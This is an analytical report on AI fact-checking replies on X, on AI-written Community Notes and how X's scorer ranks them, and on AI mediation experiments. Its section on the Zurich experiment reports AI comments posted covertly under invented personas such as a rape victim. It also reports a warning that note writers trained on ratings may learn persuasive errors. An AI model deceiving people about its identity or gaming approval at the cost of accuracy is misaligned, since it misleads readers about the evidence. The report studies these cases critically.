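A bot that applies one standard to everybody may still correct one party more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of every 1,000 requests concern Republicans' posts and 400 concern Democrats' posts, and that the bot finds 50 percent of the Republicans' posts and 40 percent of the Democrats' posts inaccurate. It will post 300 corrections to Republicans and 160 to Democrats, which will look like bias to anyone who counts only the corrections. An operator should expect this complaint and keep a record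 of the posts the bot confirmed as well as those it corrected.

People want more than fact-checking from an assistant in a thread. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek and colleagues randomly sampled 169,137 prompts in many languages from March to May 2025, along with Grok's replies, and used an LLM to sort the prompts by purpose.

| Purpose | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
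| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this real?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Understanding a post | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |
| Harassment | 0.4% | "How can you be this dumb?" |

The remaining prompts were casual chat, requests for images and messages that fitted no other category. About 77 percent of the users in the sample appeared only once, although some will have tagged Grok at other times. These figures predate March 2026, when X restricted tagging to subscribers, who may want different things from Grok.

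### How reliable the answers are

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The bots disagreed more mildly on the rest.

The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, both significantly less. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, agreement was higher and no longer significantly different from agreement among the fact-checkers, so the bot in the threads was apparently doing worse than its developer's models could.

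These percentages are easy to misread as accuracy scores. If fact-checkers disagree with one another more than a third of the time, even a perfect bot would often disagree with them. To see how much this matters, suppose every post is simply true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

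q² + (1 − q)² = 0.64

This gives q ≈ 0.76, so a bot that never made a mistake would agree with a given fact-checker only 76 percent of the time. For a bot that is right with probability r, the equation becomes:

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.545

On these assumptions r is about 0.59, which means that Grok was right 59 percent of the time and a fact-checker 76 percent.

The September version makes a larger comparison, using 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok-3, now an old model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 68 percent for Grok and 72 percent for a fact-checker. These estimates are rough because real ratings can fall between true and false, but the gap looks much smaller than it did in the first 100 posts.

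The bots also rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had labeled misleading, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), which cites an early version of the same study.

More recent verdicts look more consistent. Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models judge a sample of posts that Grok had assessed in early 2026. When the model reached a conclusion, it matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. These figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 52.6 percent. Two bots that rely on the same websites can also make the same mistake.

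Onlookers often have no easy way to check the answer. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support. An operator could fix this fairly easily by blocking any verdict that doesn't name its source.

Breaking news remains a weak point. Mantzarlis reports that Grok gave confident but false answers about US strikes on Iran, the Bondi Beach attack and the killing of Alex Pretti, and that X's head of product has publicly corrected it. The war in Iran was an especially hard test because there was far more manipulated content than in earlier conflicts and it spread much further, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). In an interview with Glauser, Martel suggests that AI systems could refer breaking news and other claims they can't easily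 verify to human fact-checkers. For example, an assistant tagged under a video of last night's explosion could refer the question instead of guessing.

### Who reads the reply

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an LLM's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers revealed that a fact-check came from Grok, people's responses split along party lines, which didn't happen when they named Perplexity.

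This is a particular problem for replies in a thread, because a tagged assistant answers under its own name. An operator can adjust the wording to reduce perceived political bias, but some readers will have made up their minds about the assistant before reading its reply.

Most replies also have very few readers. In *Asking Grok*, the median reply had 44 impressions (times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or answers. By the earlier estimate, an average correction leaves 152 fewer believers among 1,000 readers if half initially believed the claim. At that rate, 44 readers would mean about seven fewer believers. The real number is probably lower, since X may have shown the reply to some people more than once.

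Grok's speed also matters less than it seems to, because an assistant that replies only when tagged can't shorten the delay before the tag. In the same data, users who wanted to verify a post typically tagged Grok about six hours after the post appeared.

Some threads are much busier than the median. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 54.5 for people's replies, though a few very popular threads probably raised both averages. The researchers estimate that Grok's replies got 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer responses than people's replies in the same conversation.

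They conclude that Grok discourages active discussion, and suggest that the cause is its neutral tone and lack of a social identity. But fewer responses could be good in a hostile thread. The counts can't show whether people say less because Grok has answered their question or because they don't see much point in arguing with a machine.

Quick answers from Grok may also draw people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used three months of data from before Grok's arrival to project how the notes programme would have developed without it. In the three months after Grok arrived, there were significantly fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected, though something else that happened around the same time could have contributed to the drop. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts weren't significantly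 more or less likely to receive a helpful note. If Grok is replacing notes, it may be reducing volunteers' interest in the whole programme, not just in the posts it has answered about.

### Using the bot against an opponent

Some people who tag an assistant want help winning an argument rather than information. *Asking Grok* found few prompts that were open harassment, but about 30 times as many in its debate category, which covers people challenging a view or seeking support for their own. Debate prompts made up 18.6 percent of prompts from users who appeared in the sample more than once, compared with 10.3 percent of prompts from other users.

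The number of hostile requests is hard to estimate because they can use the same words as sincere ones. A worried parent might type "is this true?" under the post about the 5G mast, and so might the man who called the mother an idiot. When Wack and Warren instructed an LLM to analyse requests to Grok, they warned it that this wording carries almost no signal by itself. An assistant that tried to work out the motive would often guess wrong.

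Users also ask Grok to settle questions that evidence can't settle. Migliarini and colleagues describe a user who asked Grok to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". The next person in the conversation wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation. Grok had gone beyond facts about the candidates' records and picked a side in an election.

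An assistant's reply is harder to use against an opponent if it answers only the factual question and checks both sides' claims. Suppose the man in the mast thread writes, "Tell this idiot 5G is safe." The assistant can reply that radio waves don't break DNA directly, and that "proven to be completely safe" is also too strong. It doesn't need to mention the mother. The man gets an accurate answer, but he can't quote all of it against her without correcting himself.

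### Whether tagging Grok prevents personal attacks

People who correct others in public risk abuse, and some may tag Grok to avoid it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. The corrections concerned false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigration and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections had.

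Caramancion searched X for posts that made these claims, collected the corrections beneath them, and randomly chose ten of each kind for each topic. Random selection prevents a researcher from picking convenient examples, but it doesn't make the two kinds of correction comparable. People who write their own corrections may be ruder, or may join angrier threads. The Grok group also included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true. They hadn't contradicted the poster yet, so the poster had less reason to attack them.

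A less obvious problem is that the study included only corrections that had received a reply. Grok usually answers when someone tags it, and Caramancion doesn't specify whether that answer counted as a reply. If it did, the rule would have kept Grok corrections that no human had responded to while removing human corrections that everyone had ignored.

This could explain the whole result even if tagging Grok gave no protection. Suppose 1,000 human corrections and 1,000 Grok corrections each draw 36 personal attacks in total, with no correction attacked more than once. If only 50 of the human corrections receive any reply, the attack rate among those 50 is 72 percent. If Grok answers all 1,000 of its tags, the rate is 3.6 percent, and a random sample of 50 Grok corrections would contain no attacks about one time in six.

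The sample is also small, so finding no attacks in 50 corrections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Caramancion counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, so people may have insulted Grok instead. He acknowledges that the study can't establish cause. To do that, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to correct similar posts either by tagging Grok or by writing their own replies.

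### Covert replies on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in Reddit's r/changemyview forum to measure how well LLMs could change people's views. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) dates the comments to between November 2024 and March 2025, and The Decoder puts their number at 1,783. The researchers were not trying to correct factual errors, but the case shows what can happen when an operator hides a bot in a community.

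The comments came from dozens of accounts with invented identities. These included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. They also said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

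When the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025, they had already complained to the university and asked it to block publication. A university ethics commission had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. The university said it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal.

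Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said it was investigating how they had conducted the study.

Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, according to a draft of the study, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers measured this by counting "deltas", which users award when a comment has changed their mind. A delta doesn't show whether the change lasted. People who post in this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than the homeowner in the heat pump thread. The invented life stories may also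 have made some of the comments more persuasive.

The researchers didn't compare these comments with openly labelled ones, so the draft can't show that hiding the AI made them more persuasive. In studies of private conversations, Boissin and colleagues found that an AI label made no detectable difference, though Ballot and colleagues found a smaller effect when people knew they were talking to an AI.

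### What people in a forum have agreed to

The Zurich researchers defended their choice of forum partly by pointing out that its members ask for arguments against their own views. But those members were asking under rules that excluded AI-generated comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' objection that nobody visits the forum to debate an AI or "to be experimented upon". Agreeing to debate other people doesn't imply agreeing to debate a machine, let alone to take part in an experiment.

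The researchers could have asked the moderators, who had helped with other studies and objected partly because nobody had consulted them. A commenter on Retraction Watch argued that expecting a refusal never justifies failing to obtain consent.

Another commenter asked why it matters who wrote a comment, since the words have the same effect either way and Reddit users are pseudonymous. One answer is that people treat personal experience as evidence. When an account claims to be a rape survivor, readers give its opinion on sexual violence more weight, and if the claim is false, they have been misled about the evidence as well as the author. A covert correction bot would mislead readers in the same way if it posted about vaccines "as a nurse", even if everything else it wrote was true.

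A bot can also damage a community without inventing a life story. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people in the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans. The Twitter experiment in which human-looking accounts posted Snopes links raises a similar concern, even though the replies were polite.

### Disclosure rules

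Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A reply that an AI assistant posts openly under its own name should comply, but one from an account posing as a trauma counsellor would not.

The same article covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation using the AI must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An automated reply about a phone mast or a ballot count could fall under this rule, because nobody reviews it before it appears.

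Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply, so operators should check which deadline applies.

Platforms and communities also have their own rules. Reddit bans misleading impersonation across the whole site, but the rule against AI-generated comments was specific to r/changemyview, so a bot could comply with one and still break the other. X has long restricted automated replies to people who haven't asked for them.

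An operator who wants to post uninvited replies should therefore read both sets of rules, ask the moderators for permission, and label the account clearly as a bot. Posters also need an easy way to opt out of its replies. If the moderators say no, the operator can still offer private help to anyone who asks.

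## Attaching a note that opposing camps accept

An operator who expects a hostile audience to dismiss a bot's reply can propose a Community Note instead. Most proposed notes never appear, largely because of how X scores them.

### How X scores a note

Raters mark a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X's software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, whichever camp sent more raters would win. The software instead tries to explain each rating as a sum of four parts. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper written partly by X staff, give the formula:

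predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The global mean is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater term is how generous this rater is compared with everyone else.
- The note term is how helpful people find this note once the other parts have explained as much as they can.
- The last part is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways.

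The software searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It infers each rater's viewpoint from the notes they have liked and disliked, without any data on who is on the left or the right. On X, the inferred viewpoints closely match political leaning.

A note's score is its note term. If a rater's viewpoint already predicts that he will like a note, his approval mostly goes into the last part of the formula and adds little to the score. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main scorer currently requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a note viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some smaller checks. X recalculates the scores every hour. A note can gain or lose its place during its first two weeks, after which its status is final.

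### Two notes and four raters

Suppose people propose two notes on the homeowner's post about heat pumps. Note A links to test data on models made for cold climates. Note B links to the same data but adds that the homeowner is spreading gas industry propaganda. Three raters belong to a camp that likes heat pumps (viewpoint +1), and one belongs to a camp that distrusts them (viewpoint −1).

| Rater | Viewpoint | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
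|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four raters find each note helpful, so a simple vote would end in a tie. To score the notes, suppose that the global mean is 0.3 and that all four raters are equally generous, which makes every rater term zero. Call the note term i and the note's viewpoint f. Note A's average rating is 0.67 in the first camp and 1 in the second, so the best fit satisfies:

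0.3 + i + f = 0.67

0.3 + i − f = 1

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives 0.3 + i = 0.83, so i is 0.53 and f is −0.17. For Note B the averages are 1 and 0, so i is 0.2 and f is 0.5. Note A's i is above the threshold of 0.40, and Note B's is well below it.

In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two camps' averages, minus the global mean. Note B's score would stay at 0.2 even if a hundred more fans of heat pumps rated it helpful, and would rise only if someone from the other camp did.

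### Why few ratings lower the score

With only four ratings, even Note A would stay hidden on X. The software pulls every note term towards zero until enough ratings accumulate, so that a few friends can't push a note through. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no support. If a note has k real ratings, its score is:

score = unadjusted note term × k / (k + 8.97)

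For Note A, that is 0.53 × 4 / 12.97, or about 0.16. If later raters responded as the first four did, Note A would reach 0.40 at the 27th rating, but Note B would never reach it.

The software also penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. When either a note's quality or shared politics could explain its support, the software therefore tends to attribute that support to politics. Oddly, this means that one more favourable rating from somebody who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its score.

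Many notes stop getting ratings before they reach the threshold. Using a reconstruction of X's main scorer, Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had failed only because their note term was too low. About a third would have passed with enough further ratings like those they already had. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3 percent got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Since late 2025, X has run a second scorer that can display notes with fewer ratings, so some of these would have a better chance now.

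In practice a note needs about ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. An AI writer that focuses on obscure posts will therefore produce notes that almost nobody sees, even if they are all accurate.

### What a displayed note does

Displayed notes slow the spread of a post. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and others in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared and that views also fell. Slaughter's team compared each post with a synthetic control, an estimate based on other posts of how the same post would have spread without a note.

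Another study that Miller and colleagues cite found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103 percent. If 5 in every 100 authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 10 in 100 would do so with a note. However, the accounts that X corrects don't seem to post more carefully afterwards.

These effects start only when the note appears. Notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement, according to research that Laprevotte cites, and on average 26 hours after the post. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and 8,000 of them happen before the note appears. Cutting the remaining 2,000 by 46 percent prevents 920 reposts, or about 9 percent of the total. If the note had appeared after 5,000 reposts, it would have prevented 2,300.

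An AI writer can shorten the time spent researching and writing a note, but not the time people take to rate it. R Street Institute found that AI and human notes took about equally long to get a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours.

### Letting AI write while people decide

Li and colleagues argued that an LLM could research and write Community Notes as long as people still voted on them, because trust in the notes depends much more on who evaluates them than on who drafts them. They expected LLMs to deal quickly with the many niche claims that volunteers never reach. They expected volunteers to remain better at handling breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how readers will take them.

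X built the system largely along these lines. A new AI writer must first pass tests on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a check for abuse. The writer must also pass the test for opinionated wording. It can then submit ten notes a day for rating. If raters like its work, the limit rises to as many as 500. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

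X's own AI note writer, Community Writer, discards most of the posts it considers and most of the notes it drafts. Over four weeks in June, 682,889 posts passed through its largest feed. A prediction model dropped all but 116,649 of them as unlikely to end up with a displayed note. LLMs drafted notes for 76,787 of the rest, and notes on 8,981 of those passed further checks and went to raters. Of these posts, 946 got a displayed note from Community Writer. Another model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so that volunteers don't waste time on them.

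People also help draft X's collaborative notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a study of this system, cites laboratory research in which small teams of people wrote better notes than individuals did.

Li and colleagues warned that an LLM trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are convincing but wrong. The concern is more immediate now because the Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained on what raters have found helpful. Raters catch some mistakes. CJR found one AI note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term and another that said his presidency ended in 2021, and raters rejected both. But anybody who follows the news could spot those errors. An error in reading a table of heat pump test results would be harder to catch, especially if the note was well written and linked to a real source.

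### How raters judged one AI writer

The most detailed test so far is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Their system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It skipped 29.0 percent of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9 percent because it lacked evidence. They instructed Grok to look for sources from across the political spectrum, hoping that more raters would accept the resulting notes.

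X labels AI notes as such, but raters still scored them higher than human notes on average. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral raters, nearly as much higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. In a second version of the analysis, which used each rater's exact viewpoint, the advantage disappeared at about +0.55, and raters further to the right preferred the human notes.

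A note needs support from both camps, so extra approval from the centre and left helps it less than the average suggests. The choice of sources may partly explain that extra approval. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes. It also cited the BBC more often, while human writers more often linked to posts on X.

Raters can also attach tags that explain their rating. On the same posts, they tagged AI notes as having good sources in 58.2 percent of favourable ratings, compared with 51.2 percent for human notes, and as argumentative or biased in 15.4 percent of critical ratings, compared with 22.3 percent. But they tagged AI notes as unnecessary in 36.6 percent of critical ratings, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes. Often the AI writer had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy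 theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and videos.

Comparing the notes' final scores is harder, because a note that arrives early collects more ratings. The AI writer could act only after enough users had flagged a post, while volunteers could start at any time. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. Across the whole sample, the median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51.

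Li and Bakker dealt with this by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The gap was 0.019 after the researchers adjusted for differences between posts. Slightly more of the AI notes would have been displayed, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A simpler comparison also suggests that the advantage is small. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0 percent of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time and the human note 13.2 percent of the time. So an operator can reasonably expect a careful AI writer to match the volunteers, and perhaps do a little better.

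### Two display rates that seem to conflict

X displayed 13.07 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human notes on the same posts. But in R Street Institute's data from September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and only 8.9 percent of human ones.

Both results can be right, because the two studies counted very different sets of human notes. Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that their AI writer had also covered. These posts reached the AI writer because enough users had flagged them, so they tended to have an audience and plenty of raters. R Street counted every human note on X, including notes on posts that hardly anyone saw.

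Suppose a fifth of all human notes are on widely flagged posts, where X displays 18 percent of them. For the overall display rate to be 8.9 percent, the rate on other posts would then have to be only 6.6 percent. Human writers could therefore have half the overall rate of AI writers without being any worse at writing notes, if they wrote a larger share of their notes on posts that attract few raters.

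R Street's human total also includes notes saying a post is not misleading, which X doesn't display and AI writers can't submit. These notes make up 17.6 percent of the total, and excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.8 percent.

The two studies also looked at different AI notes. Li and Bakker studied one AI writer, whereas R Street combined 24 accounts, some much better than others. The share of AI notes rated helpful may also have changed since. By October 2026, about 9 percent of notes from X's own AI accounts were earning a helpful rating, counting notes those accounts had deleted.

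R Street tried to isolate quality by counting only notes that had received a verdict. Among those, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes succeeded. But this excludes notes that got too few ratings or that a separate filter blocked because only one camp supported them. Those two outcomes are the main risks for someone who wants to correct a claim in a partisan thread. Li and Bakker's comparison among shared raters is a fairer test of quality, though it covers only one AI writer.

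### Who writes the notes now

In about a year, AI writers went from writing almost none of the displayed notes to writing most of them. By November 2025, one was already the most prolific contributor, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). It had published 1,143 notes since the start of September under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, which X had assigned at random.

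At first nobody outside X knew who was behind most of these accounts. In May 2026, Indicator described the programme as increasingly in the hands of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X's role became public in the autumn, when its engineers published their paper and code. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), which DiResta wrote with Indicator's journalists, reports that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes in September. They also wrote 55 percent of all the notes that raters found helpful, including those by people.

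| Period | Share of notes written | Share of notes displayed | Who the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% | – | All AI writers | R Street Institute |
| March 2026 | 12.7% | – | All AI writers | R Street Institute |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | – | 50.3% | Eight AI accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 41% | 52% | X's Community Writer | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | – | 55% | X's six accounts | DiResta |

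DiResta and her colleagues point out that Community Notes was supposed to take the job of identifying misinformation away from the platform, and that X has now regained much of that power. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that X's note writer follows the same rules as everyone else's, since it uses the public interface and faces the same tests and limits.

Outsiders may face the same rules as X's engineers, but they have to pay for access to Grok or to X's posts, which often contain the evidence a note needs. X's engineers get both for free. In June, X's accounts produced about 240,000 drafts to get about 3,600 helpful notes, or roughly 67 drafts per helpful note, which few volunteers could afford. X's writers are also first to 90 percent of the posts that another AI writer covers, which gives their notes more time to collect ratings.

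### Accurate notes that never appear

This system's most serious weakness is that a true, well-sourced note can fail because one camp won't support it. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the accusation that the Los Angeles ballot count was rigged, and fact-checkers quickly published explanations. DiResta recounts that people and AI writers both proposed notes, but X displayed none of them.

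The same thing happened to DiResta's own AI writer in the weeks before the midterm elections. It submitted a note correcting a viral rumour that the politician James Talarico was in a mental institution, but the note never appeared.

A count by NewsGuard suggests that these weren't isolated cases. NewsGuard collected false claims about the midterms on X and found that 93.1 percent carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one. Musk had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of his posts about them had a note.

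The count can't show why the notes were missing. On some posts, perhaps nobody proposed one. On others, a note may have had too few ratings, or plenty of ratings from only one camp. An AI writer can supply a missing draft but can't make a hostile camp approve it. NewsGuard also chose its posts because they were false and about an election, so the result is weak evidence of how often notes appear on false claims about other topics, such as heat pumps.

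Some raters do approve political corrections across party lines, though not often. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8 percent of AI-written notes on political subjects and 5.7 percent of human-written ones.

### What the requirement for agreement is worth

X could display more notes by lowering the threshold. Laprevotte proposes a more careful change, publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already displayed. The comparison counts support and opposition in each camp separately, and the note must still qualify if one extra strongly negative rating is added.

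He tested this rule on 857,256 past notes. It would have displayed 35,945 notes that X didn't, and it would have displayed the notes the two systems shared a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, who are less likely to have sought out an argument. They rated the additional notes a little less favourably than X's usual ones, with 85.8 percent of their ratings helpful compared with 90.8 percent.

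The rule would also change how easily people can cheat. In simulated attacks, a single established account could block 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted under X's present system, but only 5.6 percent under the new rule. However, five accounts working together could push through 17.7 percent of their chosen notes under the new rule, up from 4.0 percent. Because the rule still requires support from both camps, it would mainly help good notes that have too few ratings. It would do much less for notes that one camp refuses to accept, like those on the Los Angeles count.

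Dropping the requirement would give up the main reason to use notes. DiResta has supported the programme since 2022 because people who distrust institutions may accept a correction from a crowd that includes their own side. If X displayed notes that only one camp had approved, the other camp would have good reason to treat them like any other partisan reply. The requirement also seems compatible with high accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

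An operator therefore gets the most from a note when the claim is technical, many people are seeing the post, and the answer will still matter the next day. The heat pump claim fits well, because somebody who dislikes green subsidies can still accept a test result. For a rumour about a stolen election, the operator should still propose a note, since some are accepted, but shouldn't rely on it as the only correction.

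The operator should also discourage people from treating a missing note as a sign that a post is true. Some people will, just as participants in Pennycook's experiment put more trust in headlines without a warning label. About 88 percent of notes on X still lack enough agreement to appear, and that proportion has barely changed in three years. If a user asks an assistant why a post has no note, the assistant can explain this and then answer the factual question from the evidence.

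## Mediating the dispute without ruling on it

A Community Note can correct the claim that 5G breaks DNA, but it can't settle whether a phone company should put a mast beside a playground. A correction also does little to settle a quarrel about who deserves respect. Once the man has called the mother an idiot, she is defending her judgement as a parent as well as her claim. A mediator, who doesn't take sides, may help more in these disputes.

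Mediation can also help when nobody knows the answer yet. Nobody in the mast thread has measured the exposure at the playground, so a mediator could ask both sides which measurement they would accept and who should take it. People may find it easier to agree on this before they know whom the result will favour.

Most of the evidence on AI mediation comes from volunteers in organised discussions. In the best-known experiment, the participants never spoke to each other.

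### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The mediator used two specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a now very old LLM.

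Participants usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One model drafted many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. The other model predicted how each person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combined these predictions as if counting votes, and the group ranked the statements that did best.
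5. Each person privately criticised the winning statement.
6. The system wrote revised statements, and the group ranked those too.

The method of counting votes matters. Suppose five residents rank three statements about the mast:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters | Approve the mast | Publish exposure figures, then decide | Reject the mast |
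| Two opponents | Reject the mast | Publish exposure figures, then decide | Approve the mast |
| One undecided | Publish exposure figures, then decide | Approve the mast | Reject the mast |

If only first choices counted, the compromise would come last with one vote. But three of the five residents prefer it to approving the mast, and three prefer it to rejecting the mast. A ranked method that compares statements in pairs would therefore choose the compromise. The Habermas Machine's method also prevented near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

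Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine could beat a professional. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised in response to criticism over the first version 64 to 68 percent of the time.

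The groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question grew by about 8 points on average. In a group split three to two, one person joining the majority widens the gap from 20 points to 60, so the average effect was equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change. However, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

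Minority opinions had slightly more than proportional influence on the revised statements, although participants still tended to move towards the majority view. The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

### Objections to the machine

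The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, arguing that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design choices, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different ways of combining opinions can produce very different collective choices. In the mast example, a count of first choices would have eliminated the compromise, so whoever chooses the counting method has an influence that participants may never notice.

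In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra questions whether people who interact only with a machine are deliberating at all. He thinks disagreement and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and he criticises the researchers for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust one another. He also worries that people who see an AI as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

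Members of the original team address similar concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which they first presented at a Knight Institute workshop in April 2025, a month before the letter appeared. They accept that private mediation loses much of the trust and empathy people can build face to face, but say it is unclear whether people need these to agree on a good proposal. They see the explicit counting method as an advantage because designers can adjust it to give minorities more weight. This makes the choice of weights easier to inspect, but doesn't settle who should choose them. They also suggest letting people see and correct the system's predictions of their rankings.

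Sætra's objection seems stronger for a local thread than for a policy panel. A government that wants a proposal can use a statement that strangers endorsed separately. But the people arguing about the mast may meet at the school gate the next morning, and a shared text won't help them much if they still despise each other.

### Why a thread is harder

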